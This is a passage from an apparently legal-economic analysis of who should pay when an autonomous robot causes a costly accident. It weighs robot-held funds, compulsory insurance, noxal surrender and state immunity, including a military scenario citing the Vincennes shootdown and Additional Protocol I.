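| $12 million | $12,000 | $6,000 | $6,000 | Yes | None |

A legislature that looked only at incentives could set the fund at $11 million, which is enough to make the company careful but not enough to compensate every victim. It would also have to guess the size of the loss in advance. If the robot had hit a passenger ferry, even $12 million might have been far too little.

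Compulsory insurance would compensate victims more easily than it would encourage care. Suppose the law requires a policy that covers the full $12 million. If the insurer adds nothing for its own costs, a fair premium is $12,000 per deployment without extra care and $6,000 with it. An insurer that can check whether the company recalibrates the cameras will offer the lower price to a careful company, and the company will then pay for recalibration. If the insurer cannot check and charges every company the same price, the company saves nothing by recalibrating, so more people are harmed, although they are still compensated.

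Under partial legal capacity, the company is liable for the full $12 million if the statute lets victims recover from the owner. Otherwise, the robot's assets limit what they can recover. Under noxal surrender, the company could hand over the robot instead of paying. If the robot is worth $3 million, taking care saves the company about $1,500 per deployment, again too little to justify the cost.

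A defender of electronic persons could object that the company might not have $12 million either. The economist Steven Shavell called this the "judgment proof problem" in 1986. If the company has only $2 million and no insurance, holding it fully liable has the same effect as limiting liability to the robot's fund. But making the robot a legal person does not solve this problem. The legislature has to require more capital or insurance in both cases, and with an electronic person it has two sets of accounts to inspect.

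### The same incident in a war

Suppose instead that the robot belongs to an army and the lorries are crossing a war zone in another country. The state, as owner, has paid for the robot's $2 million fund. A separate fund is most useful when an owner might go bankrupt, because it sets money aside for victims. A state can nearly always find $12 million, so the fund would protect the state's budget at the victims' expense. The state would also decide how much to put in, and could withdraw the money later unless the statute forbade it.

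Immunity rules may bar the claim before a court considers what kind of entity the robot is. In July 1988, the crew of the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner they had mistaken for a military aircraft, killing all 290 people on board. Some of the families sued the United States and companies that had built the ship's Aegis air defence system. In 1992, a federal appeals court dismissed the case. The US government had given up much of its immunity from damages claims, but not for combat in time of war, and the court held that this exception also protected the manufacturers. In 1996, the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million for the Iranian victims, but as part of a settlement with the Iranian government.

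Outside combat, product law would not necessarily help the lorry drivers' families either. In 1988, the US Supreme Court decided the case of a Marine helicopter co-pilot who drowned after a crash, allegedly because water pressure kept his escape hatch shut. It held that a military contractor is not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor warned of the dangers it knew about. The manufacturer of an armed robot built to an army's specifications could easily meet these conditions.

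Making the robot a legal person would probably not get around a foreign state's immunity. In 1994, a US appeals court held that Bolivia's air force was part of the state itself rather than a separate agency, because armed forces are so closely bound up with the structure of a state. A court could reason the same way about a robot that fights for a state, whatever that state's own statute calls it. If the court did treat the robot as separate, the victims could claim only against its $2 million.

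If immunity means that neither the state nor the fund has to pay, extra care costs $5,000 and saves no money. The victims are $12 million short unless the state pays voluntarily. Voluntary payments are unlikely to be enough, since a US law passed in December 2019 allowed the Defense Department to spend no more than $3 million a year on them, a quarter of the loss from this one incident. Insurance may not cover the loss either, because many policies exclude losses from war.

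A legislature can waive the state's immunity in its own courts and let the victims claim the full $12 million from the state, without making the robot a defendant. This would secure compensation, but it might not make the army careful, because the officer who skips the check does not pay the damages and $12 million is a tiny part of a large defence budget.

It would therefore be better to order the army to carry out the check than to hope it will do so to avoid paying claims. Article 57 of the first Additional Protocol already requires people who plan or decide on an attack to take all feasible precautions when choosing weapons and methods, in order to avoid or at least minimise harm to civilians. If recalibrating the cameras is feasible, an officer cannot justify skipping it by showing that it would have saved the robot's fund only $1,000. A legislature that wants both care and compensation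 can keep classifying the robot as a weapon, make the check compulsory, and waive immunity so that the treasury is liable for the whole loss.
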